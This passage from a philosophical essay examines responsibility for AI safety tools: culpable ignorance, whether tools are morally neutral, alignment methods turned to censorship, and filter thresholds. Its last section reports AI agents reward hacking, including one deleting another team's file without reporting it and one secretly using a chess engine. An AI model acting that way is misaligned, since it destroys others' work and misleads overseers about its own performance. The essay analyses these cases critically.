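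One participant compared the work to making machinery that makes pipes. A customer might use the machine to make gun barrels, and the participant said "I don't know how I stop" that "because I didn't make the gun." This argument is about control and doesn't depend on whether the machine is morally neutral. Its weakness is that it treats control as all or nothing.

Another team in the study used its partial control over how its product could be used. It supplied tools for detecting whether a picture contains a face, and removed the parts that made it too easy to adapt the tools to identify whose face it is. Anyone could still build an identification system from them, but it would take more work. Widder and Nafus suggest that engineers should ask what their product makes easier or harder, instead of whether they fully control its use.

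Knowledge was also partial and often depended on who happened to look. The only woman in the study examined videos from a client that wanted software to track garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would count a worker's break as doing nothing, and her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. Elsewhere, a researcher who talked to customers said that filling in his company's ethics assessments wasn't his role. Engineers often completed them, although he thought someone in his position might have more to contribute. The virtual-reality company had met most of its customers in person but expected to stop doing so as it grew.

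Widder and Nafus propose different remedies for people with different attitudes to modularity. Those who accept it could divide the work more clearly and send a document with each model, in which every firm records what it knows about the model's flaws and uses. Those who want stronger connections between firms could put such duties into contracts. Customers could also regularly ask suppliers questions, such as whether people had consented to the use of their data. Those who reject modularity could build software together with the people it will affect. One researcher built a patient intake form this way with community health workers in North Carolina, which took 19 months of weekly meetings and further meetings after that.

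A shared document would be the easiest of these to introduce, but it helps only if the next firm reads it. For the pharmacy, stronger connections between firms look more promising, because one question about combined doses might have exposed the problem. Building everything with the people affected would be very hard for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot meet everyone who might use it.

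A sample of 27 volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between concern and action among people who build software on models that others trained. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed 86 and compared the results with 874 incidents in a public database of AI failures. In the survey, 96% said it was very or extremely important to check the data behind a ready-made model. But only three of the 18 interviewees described examining datasets, and five described looking up information about the model. Eight relied on model suppliers to follow good safety practice, often because they trusted a supplier's reputation.

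Practical obstacles, not just carelessness, held the developers back. When Gao and colleagues asked what got in their way, poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied for first, so a developer who wanted to check a model might have lacked both the information and the people to do it. The developers had less excuse for not collecting safety feedback from their users, which was the least common practice in the survey. Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too much on the software, was involved in about 31% of the incidents in the database, although the developers had rated it the least important of their concerns. This comparison is loose, because these developers had not necessarily built the systems involved.

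### When ignorance is no excuse

Ignorance excuses people only if they aren't to blame for it. Philosophers call ignorance that someone should have avoided "culpable ignorance". The person is to blame because they could have found out earlier and didn't. A firm that says "we didn't know" therefore has to explain why it didn't ask, keep records or run a test.

The chain may reply that looking would not have helped. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar A.D. Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. That may be true of particular errors, but Thompson's standard only requires people to foresee the kind of mistake. Pharmacists know that many cold remedies contain paracetamol and that customers overlook it. The chain employs pharmacists, so it could have thought of the problem even if it knew nothing about language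 models, which makes its ignorance harder to excuse than the developer's.

Asking is often the easiest way to find out. The chain could have asked the filter firm whether the filter added up doses from different medicines, and the filter firm could have asked what the assistant was for. Suppliers may refuse to answer, and a small business with a standard contract cannot make them. But a business that gets no answer knows that it lacks the information. If the chain launches the assistant anyway, it knowingly risks its customers' health, even though it could have stopped the assistant from discussing medicines. A supplier that conceals a known fault also deserves blame, because it prevents others from taking precautions.

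Record-keeping is harder to encourage. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its AI closely collects evidence that a regulator could use against it, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. If ignorance were always an excuse, firms would be better off not monitoring. It seems fairer to judge them by what a reasonably careful firm would have known. For example, a careful pharmacy chain would have recorded how often its pharmacists corrected the AI assistant, and a few corrected doses would have been a warning.

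Still, a firm can have good reasons not to look. A filter firm that stored every question about somebody's health would hold a lot of sensitive information. It might do better to study a small sample, or to leave the records with the chain and ask for a summary.

The Dutch tax authority pleaded ignorance after its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood AI model. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument and insisted that an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its results. The tax authority's poor understanding was arguably part of its wrongdoing, because it pursued people for money based on scores it could not explain.

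The amount of testing we should expect from a firm depends on what it can manage. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees complained that there is no measure for deciding whether a model is safe enough. A small company cannot examine a model as thoroughly as its developer can, but it can try the finished product on the questions it expects. A pharmacist could write fifty questions about common remedies in an afternoon. The pharmacy chain should know that developers update their models, even if nobody tells it when, so it would need to repeat the test from time to time.

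Ignorance is a good excuse when no reasonable inquiry would have uncovered the danger. A developer with millions of customers cannot follow what each of them does, though it can expect that some will use the model for medical questions. Someone who publishes a free filter may not know who has installed it. But suppliers partly choose how much they know. One company in Widder and Nafus's study released the same software both as open source and as a download that required an email address. A participant from the company preferred the download because it let the company contact its customers. A filter firm that collected email addresses could warn its users about a fault.

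Some people inside a firm may have an excuse that the firm lacks. Another participant, an engineer, did not know whether the US Army was using the software, and wanted to be told where people used it and for what purpose. If the sales department knew but never told the engineer, the engineer could not be blamed for not knowing, but the firm could hardly claim that it didn't know.

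## Whether a tool that serves any purpose is morally neutral

A supplier that knows exactly what its customers are doing can still disown the results. The participant who compared AI work to making pipe machinery cited a lack of control. Another common excuse, which philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, is that a tool is neither good nor bad in itself, so only its users can do right or wrong with it. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, quotes a version from David Sarnoff, the founder of the broadcaster NBC, who complained that people make technology a scapegoat for "the sins of those who wield" it.

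Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis that a tool that serves any purpose is morally neutral, but it remains popular with engineers and the general public. If any safety tools are neutral, the most likely ones are filters and proof tools that let the customer choose the rules.

### Pitt's argument for neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the thesis its fullest defence in 2014, in an article with the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill" in its title. By a value, Pitt means someone's endorsement of a state of affairs that moves them to act. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

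1. If tools contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values by observing the tools.
2. Nobody can identify values by observing tools.
3. So tools either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second step with the example of road bridges on Long Island. The city planner Robert Moses is said to have made them too low for buses in order to keep black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Pitt argues that even if the story is true, the drawings show only numbers, such as the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in them makes the height racist and the depth innocent. He adds that an object can mean different things to different people. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional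 career, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain.

The "trivial sense" in the conclusion covers cases such as engineers switching to a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings. They must decide how sure they need to be that the new method is safe, which means weighing cost against safety. Pitt thinks all human decisions involve values in this way, so we learn nothing special about technology by saying that the ceiling contains the engineers' judgement.

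Pitt also worries that people who believe tools carry values will blame machines for their own choices. Miller replies that the neutrality thesis offers just as good an excuse. Arms dealers say they merely provide neutral tools, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, claimed at the Nuremberg trials to have dealt only with technical matters.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out how strong Pitt's thesis is. Pitt holds that tools *cannot* contain values, so a single value-laden tool would refute it. A critic who finds such a tool can still agree that hammers are neutral, so a general-purpose filter might be neutral even if Pitt is wrong.

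### Looking for values in the design

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. Against the first, Miller argues that values can be present without being noticed. Dividers on a city bench, for example, stop homeless people from sleeping there, and they work well partly because most passers-by never think about their purpose.

Miller proposes a test to challenge the second premise. A tool embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The furnaces in the Nazi death camps meet these conditions. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster, and they mixed the ashes of different people, which an ordinary crematorium has no reason to do.

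Miller's test works well for furnaces like these, but few tools meet its last condition. Even the dividers on a bench may help a frail person stand up. A filter that blocks whatever its owner lists has many innocent uses, so the test gives no reason to call it value-laden. If the filter came with a fixed list of forbidden political opinions, it would probably count as value-laden, because the list would have no other use.

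Miller also answers the charge of triviality by arguing that values in technology matter more than those in most decisions because technology lasts. Racial segregation lost its legal and political support in America, but the low bridges are still there. The designers of New York's subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up again.

Heyndels agrees that tools can carry values but thinks that Miller's arguments fail. To refute the first premise, Miller needs a value that nobody could identify by observation, not just one that most people overlook. Miller offers the example of a blind woman who admires excellence in archery but cannot recognise a good archer. Heyndels replies that she might recognise one from how the archer talks or how long each shot takes. Sighted people could also recognise one by watching. Miller also argues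 that the shape and reflective surface of a danger sign express the value of safety. Pitt could reply that the metal itself contains no such value and that people give the sign its meaning.

Heyndels thinks that Pitt's real mistake is to treat tools as just physical objects. Physics can describe a car's mass and shape but not whether it is broken, because "broken" means that the car fails to do what it is for. A full description of a tool must therefore include its function, and researchers identify functions all the time. Historians have studied why Moses wanted low bridges, and some dispute that racism was the reason. They disagree about evidence, so people can investigate what the bridges were for. Once we know what a tool is for, we can often tell which values it serves. A sea dike, for example, protects people from floods.

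A tool can also have unintended functions. In 2009 a camera made by HP followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels says such a product goes against fairness even if its designers meant no harm. This is especially relevant to safety tools, whose builders usually mean well.

This is a good answer to Pitt's second premise, but it leaves a problem for tools with many uses. Heyndels accepts that users can change a tool's values, so a tool invented for a good purpose can come to embody a bad one if most people use it badly. A defender of neutrality could reply that in this case the values belonged to the users all along.

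### What a tool makes easier

Klenk avoids this problem by asking what a tool enables people to do, whatever its designer had in mind. Designers' intentions are hard to discover, since someone who makes a part out of wood may want to save money, buy from local suppliers or give it a smooth surface. Two manufacturers could also make identical products with opposite intentions, and it would be odd if one product were good and the other bad.

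Klenk borrows the idea of an "affordance" from psychology. A tool affords an action if it makes people who want to do it more likely to succeed. Affordances depend on the user as well as the object. For example, a chair affords lifting only to people strong enough to lift it. On this account, a tool has positive value if there is reason to welcome the ability it gives people, and negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. An AK-47 rifle makes killing easy, so it has negative value even if nobody ever fires it.

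Klenk also considers a comic film in which a murderer takes years to kill someone with a spoon. A spoon can be used to kill, but only with great difficulty. If every possible use counted equally, almost every object would embody almost every value, and the account would be useless. The important question is therefore how much easier a tool makes something than it was before. A safety method might make both protection and censorship much easier, and it would then make a moral difference.

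Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, puts this comparison in economic terms. An invention reduces the money, time, effort or discomfort needed to reach some goal. Morrow's example is Iris, a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York. A Broadway show is worth 10 points to her, a local show is worth 5, and each hour of travel takes away 1. With six hours of travel, Broadway is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so she sees the local show. A fast train then cuts the round trip to two hours, which makes Broadway worth 10 − 2 = 8, and she goes. The train has changed what she does, although her tastes are the same and nobody has forced her.

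Morrow uses this model to argue against a careful version of the neutrality thesis, which holds that a new technology can do net harm only if its users don't know what they are doing or have preferences that deserve condemnation. Industrial fishing boats are a counterexample. Each crew wants to earn a living and does better by catching more, whatever the other crews do, but together they may catch so many fish that the stock collapses. Television is another. It offers immediate entertainment, so people may stay at home and watch it even when they would have gained more in the long run from learning an instrument or joining a local group.

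A commentary from IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies, objects to Morrow's paper on the grounds that crews who know about overfishing deserve some blame. Morrow answers that morality cannot demand endless sacrifice, especially when one crew's restraint would save hardly any fish. Both views have some merit. The crews may each be slightly to blame, but their small faults together don't account for the loss of a fishery, and the boats are an important part of the explanation. The commentary also notes that technology can push people towards good behaviour. For instance, cheap monitoring makes fishing quotas easier to enforce.

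### Safety methods as tools for censorship

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI model behave as people intend. A developer can use the same methods to make a model refuse to explain how to make a bomb or refuse to discuss a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit*, call them "purpose-agnostic tools". Ball and Hackemann belong to the field they criticise and mean the phrase as a warning, but a vendor could use it as an excuse.

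Ball and Hackemann are concerned about censorship, which puts information out of users' reach, and manipulation, in which a model gives people slanted answers, often without their knowing. Since all alignment suppresses or changes some answers, they need to say what counts as misuse. Their definition covers any use that violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information. It also covers any use that serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

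The human rights criterion is clear enough in extreme cases, although Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that societies disagree about where hate speech begins. The private interests criterion is less strict than they suggest. A company that quietly stops its popular chatbot from recommending competitors' products might meet it, even though many people would consider that ordinary business.

Ball and Hackemann divide alignment methods into three stages, which differ in how much effort they take and how deeply they change a model.

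| Stage | What it requires | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Control of the whole training process, great computing power and expertise | Fundamental, because the model never learns what the developer removed |
| Adjusting the model after training | Access to the model itself and a moderate to high amount of computing power | Lasting, though people can train it away or get round it |
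| Controls during use | Access to the running system and often very little computing power | Superficial, and easy to add, change or remove |

Developers routinely filter training data to remove duplicates, personal details and pornography. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies also remove politically "problematic" material and compile lists of keywords that violate "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text for training AI models. Ball and Hackemann add that even Western models avoid some topics when users write in simplified Chinese, because government censorship has shaped the Chinese text they were trained on. This is evidence that ordinary censorship can affect models built outside China, but the Western developers were not using a safety method to censor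 anyone.

After training, developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers or a written set of principles. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Apart from their content, these collections closely resemble the test suites that safety organisations build. This is probably the paper's clearest example of one method serving opposite purposes.

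While a model is in use, its operator can give it hidden instructions or filter its answers. When *Financial Times* journalists tested the Chinese model Yi-large, they saw an answer criticising President Xi Jinping turn into a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Private companies can do similar things. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that he disagreed with, and Grok later promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to give antisemitic answers and praise Hitler.

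These cases show that governments and companies use the same kinds of methods as safety researchers, but they are weaker evidence that safety research has made censorship more effective. Writing a list of keywords or a hidden instruction takes little research, and a government can simply ban foreign models, as China has. The research may matter more for filters that use a language model, which can remove a viewpoint however people express it, rather than just specific words such as the name of an event. Ball and Hackemann don't measure how much difference this makes in practice.

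They also describe a possible counterpart to Morrow's fishing boats. An AI company that wants to sell in a country with strict censorship laws could tune a separate model for that country, but this is expensive, and it may be cheaper to apply the strictest rules to all its users. This could happen even if nobody at the company favoured censorship. If the largest companies all did it, one government's rules would limit what people everywhere could learn.

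### Whether better alignment makes misuse easier

Safety researchers face a harder choice if misuse becomes easier as alignment improves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?* for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean hypothetical AI that is much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. In their account, an AI this capable could take control from humanity if its goals differed from those its designers intended. But if it reliably did what its operators wanted, the operators could use it to take control themselves.

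The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger of misuse follows from the meaning of "alignment", because a fully aligned AI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because the danger depends on whose goals the AI follows. An AI that took account of everyone whose interests matter morally would ignore none of them. Alignment also comes in degrees, so it may be possible to align an AI enough to prevent a takeover without making disastrous misuse likely. Whether better alignment raises the risk of misuse therefore depends on the alignment method.

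Some researchers think that several current alignment methods could probably serve harmful purposes too. Alignment makes AI predictable and useful, and it is hard to carry out an elaborate plan with a system that behaves unpredictably. The same methods are also available to other people. Someone who obtains a carefully aligned model can retrain it to serve different goals, and often needs very little extra training to undo the safeguards. In a paper on training models with written principles, Anthropic researchers acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

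How much the risk grows depends on who has access. Anyone who can type a question can attempt a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get round a model's restrictions. Retraining a model or directly changing its internal workings requires more access. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with the skill can do all three.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that research on robustness may be an exception. This research is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, without steering the model towards new goals, so it can't be misused as directly. Censorship makes this exception look doubtful. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get round internet blocks. A filter that withstands every jailbreak would be better at protecting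 children and also at enforcing a ban on political criticism.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their conclusion is speculative, and they looked at only a few methods. They don't think researchers should give up on alignment, which may be worth having even if it always increases the risk of misuse. But they want every technical paper on alignment to include a short assessment of whether the method would help irresponsible or malicious people. However, Ball and Hackemann cite a study of similar statements, which researchers wrote for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2020. Most authors considered the impact of their work only superficially and emphasised its benefits. ICML, the conference that accepted Ball and Hackemann's paper, lets authors use a stock sentence when the effects of their work are well established.

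### Why the maker of a neutral tool may still be responsible

Even if a tool favours no particular purpose, its maker can still be responsible for uses that anyone could foresee. People who say "it's only a tool" often treat the tool's neutrality as if it ruled out that responsibility. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a man who has just said that he is going to break into his neighbour's house. The crowbar is neutral, but the shopkeeper has still done something wrong by selling it while knowing what the man planned to do.

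Even if a tool isn't morally neutral, its maker doesn't automatically deserve blame. Morrow rejects the neutrality thesis but says this leaves open what inventors owe to society. Inventors often cannot predict how people will use an invention decades later, and few people blame the pioneers of aviation for the bombing of cities. Inventors might also stop inventing if they feared punishment for every misuse.

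Whether a tool is neutral still has some bearing on whether to build it. Miller thinks expected misuse is a weaker reason against building a tool than the evil embodied in a tool like a gas chamber, because the good uses count in favour of building it. That seems right for filters. But it means the maker has to compare the good uses with the bad ones, and can't just say "it's only a tool".

In the pharmacy case, neutrality is hardly relevant. The chain used the filter for the purpose the firm had sold it for, and the filter failed. The firm's responsibility therefore depends on what it promised and how carefully it did its work. A neutrality defence is worth considering only when a customer uses a working tool for a bad purpose.

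Philosophers call a person's share in somebody else's wrong "complicity". In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally join a common project are accountable for what the group does, even if their own contribution made no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircrew took part that no individual had much effect on the result. By this standard, an engineer who tunes a filter for a censorship ministry shares responsibility for the censorship, even if the ministry could have managed without help. The standard does not implicate a researcher who publishes a general method, because the researcher has not joined the ministry's project.

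A supplier that cares only about being paid is harder to classify. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a supplier can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aim, if it knew or should have known that it was contributing to a wrong. How much blame it deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly it acted, and how much it contributed, and it deserves more if it also shares the aim.

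Three imaginary makers of filters show how knowledge, contribution and ease of replacement can vary.

| Maker | What it knows | How much it contributes | How easily others could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who publishes a general filtering method | That some government might use it for censorship | Usually little | Fairly easily, if others work on the same problem |
| A firm that sells its standard filter to a state broadcaster | Whatever it learns by asking the broadcaster about its plans | A working product | Easily, if rivals sell similar filters |
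| A firm that trains a filter to catch criticism of the president | Exactly what the filter is for | Expert work on the censorship itself | With difficulty, if few firms have the skill |

The firm that trains a filter to catch criticism is clearly complicit. The researcher has the best case for avoiding blame, although publishing a method without considering censorship is harder to excuse now that there are documented cases. The firm with the standard filter is in between. It should find out what the broadcaster intends to block, since the broadcaster might want to keep obscenities off a children's website or to hide news of a protest. If the firm deliberately avoids asking, its ignorance doesn't excuse it.

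### How good the maker's defences are

Makers often say that someone else would build the tool if they didn't. Thompson objected that this would also excuse every possible replacement, and on Kutz's account it doesn't excuse anyone who takes part in a wrong.

Still, how easily a tool could be replaced matters when its maker is deciding what to do. If ten firms sell the same filter, one firm's refusal will protect few people. But makers should check whether a replacement would do as much harm, since it might arrive years later, work less well or come from a firm that screens its customers more carefully. A maker who cannot prevent misuse can still make it harder, as did the team that stripped down its face-detection tools.

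The 2023 forum post *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* considers whether a safety researcher's work makes any difference when perhaps 300,000 people work on AI. Its author thinks it does, because only a small fraction of them work on any one problem. About 50 papers at ICML in 2022 concerned robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would have been about a fiftieth of that work. Few of those papers aimed at very advanced AI, and the author guesses that a researcher with that aim has only about ten effective competitors. These are rough guesses, and one conference is only part of a field, but the author is right to count only the people who would do the same work.

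The post gives one example of researchers who did make a difference. Safety researchers worked on training models with human ratings before companies pursued it for profit, and it turned out to be commercially valuable. If they had not worked on it, someone else might well have developed it, but perhaps later.

The replacement argument would also deny firms credit for the good their tools do, so a firm cannot fairly use it only to excuse harms. If the maker of a filter gets no blame for its misuse because someone else would have made it, then the maker gets no credit for the children the filter protects either.

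Makers who want credit for the benefits can argue instead that the benefits outweigh the misuse. This is a strong defence of alignment research as a whole, and Ball and Hackemann accept it. They point to reported suicides connected with chatbots that had faulty alignment or none, and to the help criminals could get from models without safeguards. Stopping the research would leave people exposed to those dangers, and governments would still have other ways to censor.

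But the benefits of a tool don't justify every sale of it. The good that a web filter does for children in one country is no reason to sell it to a secret police force in another. The people who benefit are often not the people who suffer, and a journalist whose work the filter hides may get nothing in return. The firm can usually keep most of the benefits while refusing the worst customers.

Sometimes the good and the harm are harder to separate. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid agencies in the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The agencies kept refugees alive, but some of the killers controlled the camps and took some of the aid. Lepora and Goodin argue that it can be right to contribute to a wrong for the sake of a greater good, but that the contributor still bears some responsibility for the wrong. A researcher who publishes a filtering method is in a similar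 position in one respect, because anyone can read the paper, including people who would use the method for censorship. Even if publication is justified, the researcher may still have a duty to help limit the damage, for example by working on tests that reveal political censorship. Ball and Hackemann call for tests of this kind, which outsiders could run without the developer's cooperation.

The remaining defence is that makers should not impose their own values on lawful users. Ball and Hackemann discuss a libertarian version. People can write extremist pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to read every document. Adults who ask an AI model for information arguably deserve similar freedom. This is a good reason for a toolmaker not to supervise what people write or read.

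Respect for users' freedom is a much weaker reason for selling filters to anyone who wants one than for selling word processors. A customer uses a word processor to write, but uses a filter to control what other people can read, and those people may have had no say. The toolmaker cannot claim to respect their freedom while helping the customer restrict it.

The law doesn't settle what counts as misuse either. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. A filter that removes criticism of the government may help a company obey those rules. The company would then be using the filter lawfully, but it would still be misuse by Ball and Hackemann's human rights criterion.

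On the other hand, a few large toolmakers could do harm by refusing customers whose politics they dislike. Ball and Hackemann fear this kind of private power over what the public can read. They want many competing models, partly because no single model is likely to be fully neutral. The same reasoning applies to filters, since a customer that one firm refuses should be able to go to another.

A toolmaker can avoid both problems by refusing work only on narrow grounds. It could sell to any newspaper, church or political party, but decline to build a filter that hides evidence of government abuses. It could also require customers to tell users which subjects they block. A church could still keep blasphemy off its chatbot, and its members could look for the blocked material elsewhere. A government that wanted to hide a massacre would probably reject the condition, because telling users that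 the subject is blocked would draw attention to it.

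## The value judgements inside tests, filters and proofs

A toolmaker that chooses its customers carefully still has to decide how its tools will work. Every filter makes mistakes, for example, so someone has to decide which kind of mistake it should make more often. In a safety tool, such judgements can affect how many people get hurt, although Pitt, the defender of the value-neutrality thesis, dismissed them as trivial.

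### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is the danger of reaching a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that this risk brings ethics into science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

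Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists face the same problem long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists examined slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes the chemical look more dangerous than counting them as healthy. Readers who see only the final figure may not know that the pathologists had to make this choice.

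In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. People would want to be surer that the batch is safe before giving it to children than before giving it to animals. No single standard of evidence suits both uses, so the laboratory would do better to state the probability that the batch is safe.

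Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 97% confident is just a state of mind, and doesn't require accepting a further hypothesis. That seems right for a scientist's private opinion but less convincing for advice, because an adviser has to put the opinion into a form that other people can use. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly on these grounds. For example, an adviser may have to rate a risk as "low", "medium" or "high" while thinking that it lies between low and medium. The evidence alone doesn't settle whether to round up, which might waste money, or down, which might lead to deaths.

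### The pharmacy's filter

A filter has less freedom than an adviser because it can only block an answer or let it through. Filters commonly score each answer by how dangerous it looks and block everything above a threshold. If the firm that makes the filter lowers the threshold, the filter will catch more dangerous answers but also block more harmless ones.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives 1,000,000 answers a month, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the firm offers two settings.

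| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers caught | 980 (98%) | 900 (90%) |
| Dangerous answers missed | 20 | 100 |
| Safe answers wrongly blocked | 49,950 (5%) | 4,995 (0.5%) |

Setting A stops 80 more dangerous answers than B but also blocks 44,955 more safe ones. Since 44,955 ÷ 80 is about 562, B is better only if missing a dangerous answer is less than about 562 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad should prefer B, because A's mistakes add up to 20 × 100 + 49,950 = 51,950 and B's to 100 × 100 + 4,995 = 14,995. Someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad should prefer A, because the totals are then 69,950 for A and 104,995 for B.

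Testing the filter more thoroughly won't reveal the right figure. If a blocked answer only means the customer has to phone a pharmacist, while a wrong dose can destroy her liver, even 1,000 may seem too low. But many customers who get a dangerous answer will check the packet and come to no harm, and some who get no answer will guess. Facts about how customers behave would help, but someone would still have to weigh a rare serious injury against a lot of minor inconvenience.

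Choosing the most accurate setting would not let the firm avoid the comparison, because accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. Setting A makes 49,970 mistakes a month and B makes 5,095. Switching the filter off would leave only the 1,000 dangerous answers, so it would be the most accurate option, at 99.9%. It would be the right choice only for someone who thinks a missed dangerous answer is less bad than about five and a half wrongly blocked harmless ones.

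The best setting also depends on how common dangerous answers are, which the firm may not know. If 5,000 of the million answers were dangerous and the filter caught the same percentages, the break-even figure would fall from 562 to about 112. So a chain that gets mostly shampoo questions might want a different setting from one that gets mostly medicine questions, even if both care equally about their customers.

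The firm can't say that its filter catches 98% of dangerous answers until somebody has labelled a sample of answers as dangerous or safe, and some answers are as hard to classify as Douglas's doubtful slides. An answer that would take someone slightly over the daily paracetamol limit might not hurt most adults but could hurt someone with a damaged liver. If the filter usually misses such answers and the firm relabels them as safe, its measured catch rate will go up, but customers will be no safer.

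The firm can follow Jeffrey's recommendation up to a point by selling the scores and letting each buyer choose a threshold. His vaccine example supports this, since a pharmacy and a games shop might buy the same filter and need very different thresholds. But the pharmacy chain can't simply pass the score on. A customer with flu would have little use for a message that her answer has a 7% chance of being dangerous, so someone has to decide whether to show her the answer.

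The chain could send suspicious answers to a pharmacist instead of blocking them. At one minute each, reviewing the 50,930 answers that setting A flags would take about 849 hours a month, and the 5,895 that B flags would take about 98. Only about 2% of the answers A flags would be dangerous, so tired pharmacists might start approving them without much thought. Referral reduces the harm from wrongly blocking an answer, but the chain must then decide how much of its pharmacists' time the extra safety is worth.

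### What counts as cheating

Testers can follow Jeffrey more easily because they don't have to block anything. They can publish how often a system fails and let readers decide what to do about it, but someone must first define what counts as a failure.

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call "reward hacking". For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the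 agent shouldn't cross.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and two of Anthropic's Claude models in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one of Faisal's examples, a user asked an agent to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. To call this cheating, someone has to decide that the real goal was to free up space without disrupting anyone's work, or that an agent should not delete other people's files. Both judgements seem reasonable, but a different tester might have called the agent careless and left the case out of the count. Averaging over scenarios is also a choice, because it gives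 the destruction of a colleague's work the same weight as a fairly harmless shortcut.

NIST defines cheating on an evaluation as solving the task in a way that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model breaks no stated rule and doesn't understand what the evaluator expected. This definition suits NIST's purpose of finding out whether a test measures what it should. If a model looks up the answers to a programming test, its score is misleading whatever the instructions were.

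An experiment with chess shows how much can depend on the definition. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's Astra model was told that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. A strong chess program was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, won 19 and never disclosed using it. Hoang then tried two changes to the wording, neither of which prohibited the chess program. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning, Astra never used the program in five games and lost all five. When "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", it used the program in only one of ten games.

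If the tester wanted Astra to choose its own moves, Astra cheated in all 20 original games by NIST's definition. Hoang thinks testers should distinguish between failing to guess an unstated rule and knowingly breaking one, and the experiment weakens the case that Astra knowingly broke one. Some suspicion remains, because an honest player who thought the program was allowed might have mentioned using it. The experiment was also small and covered only one task.

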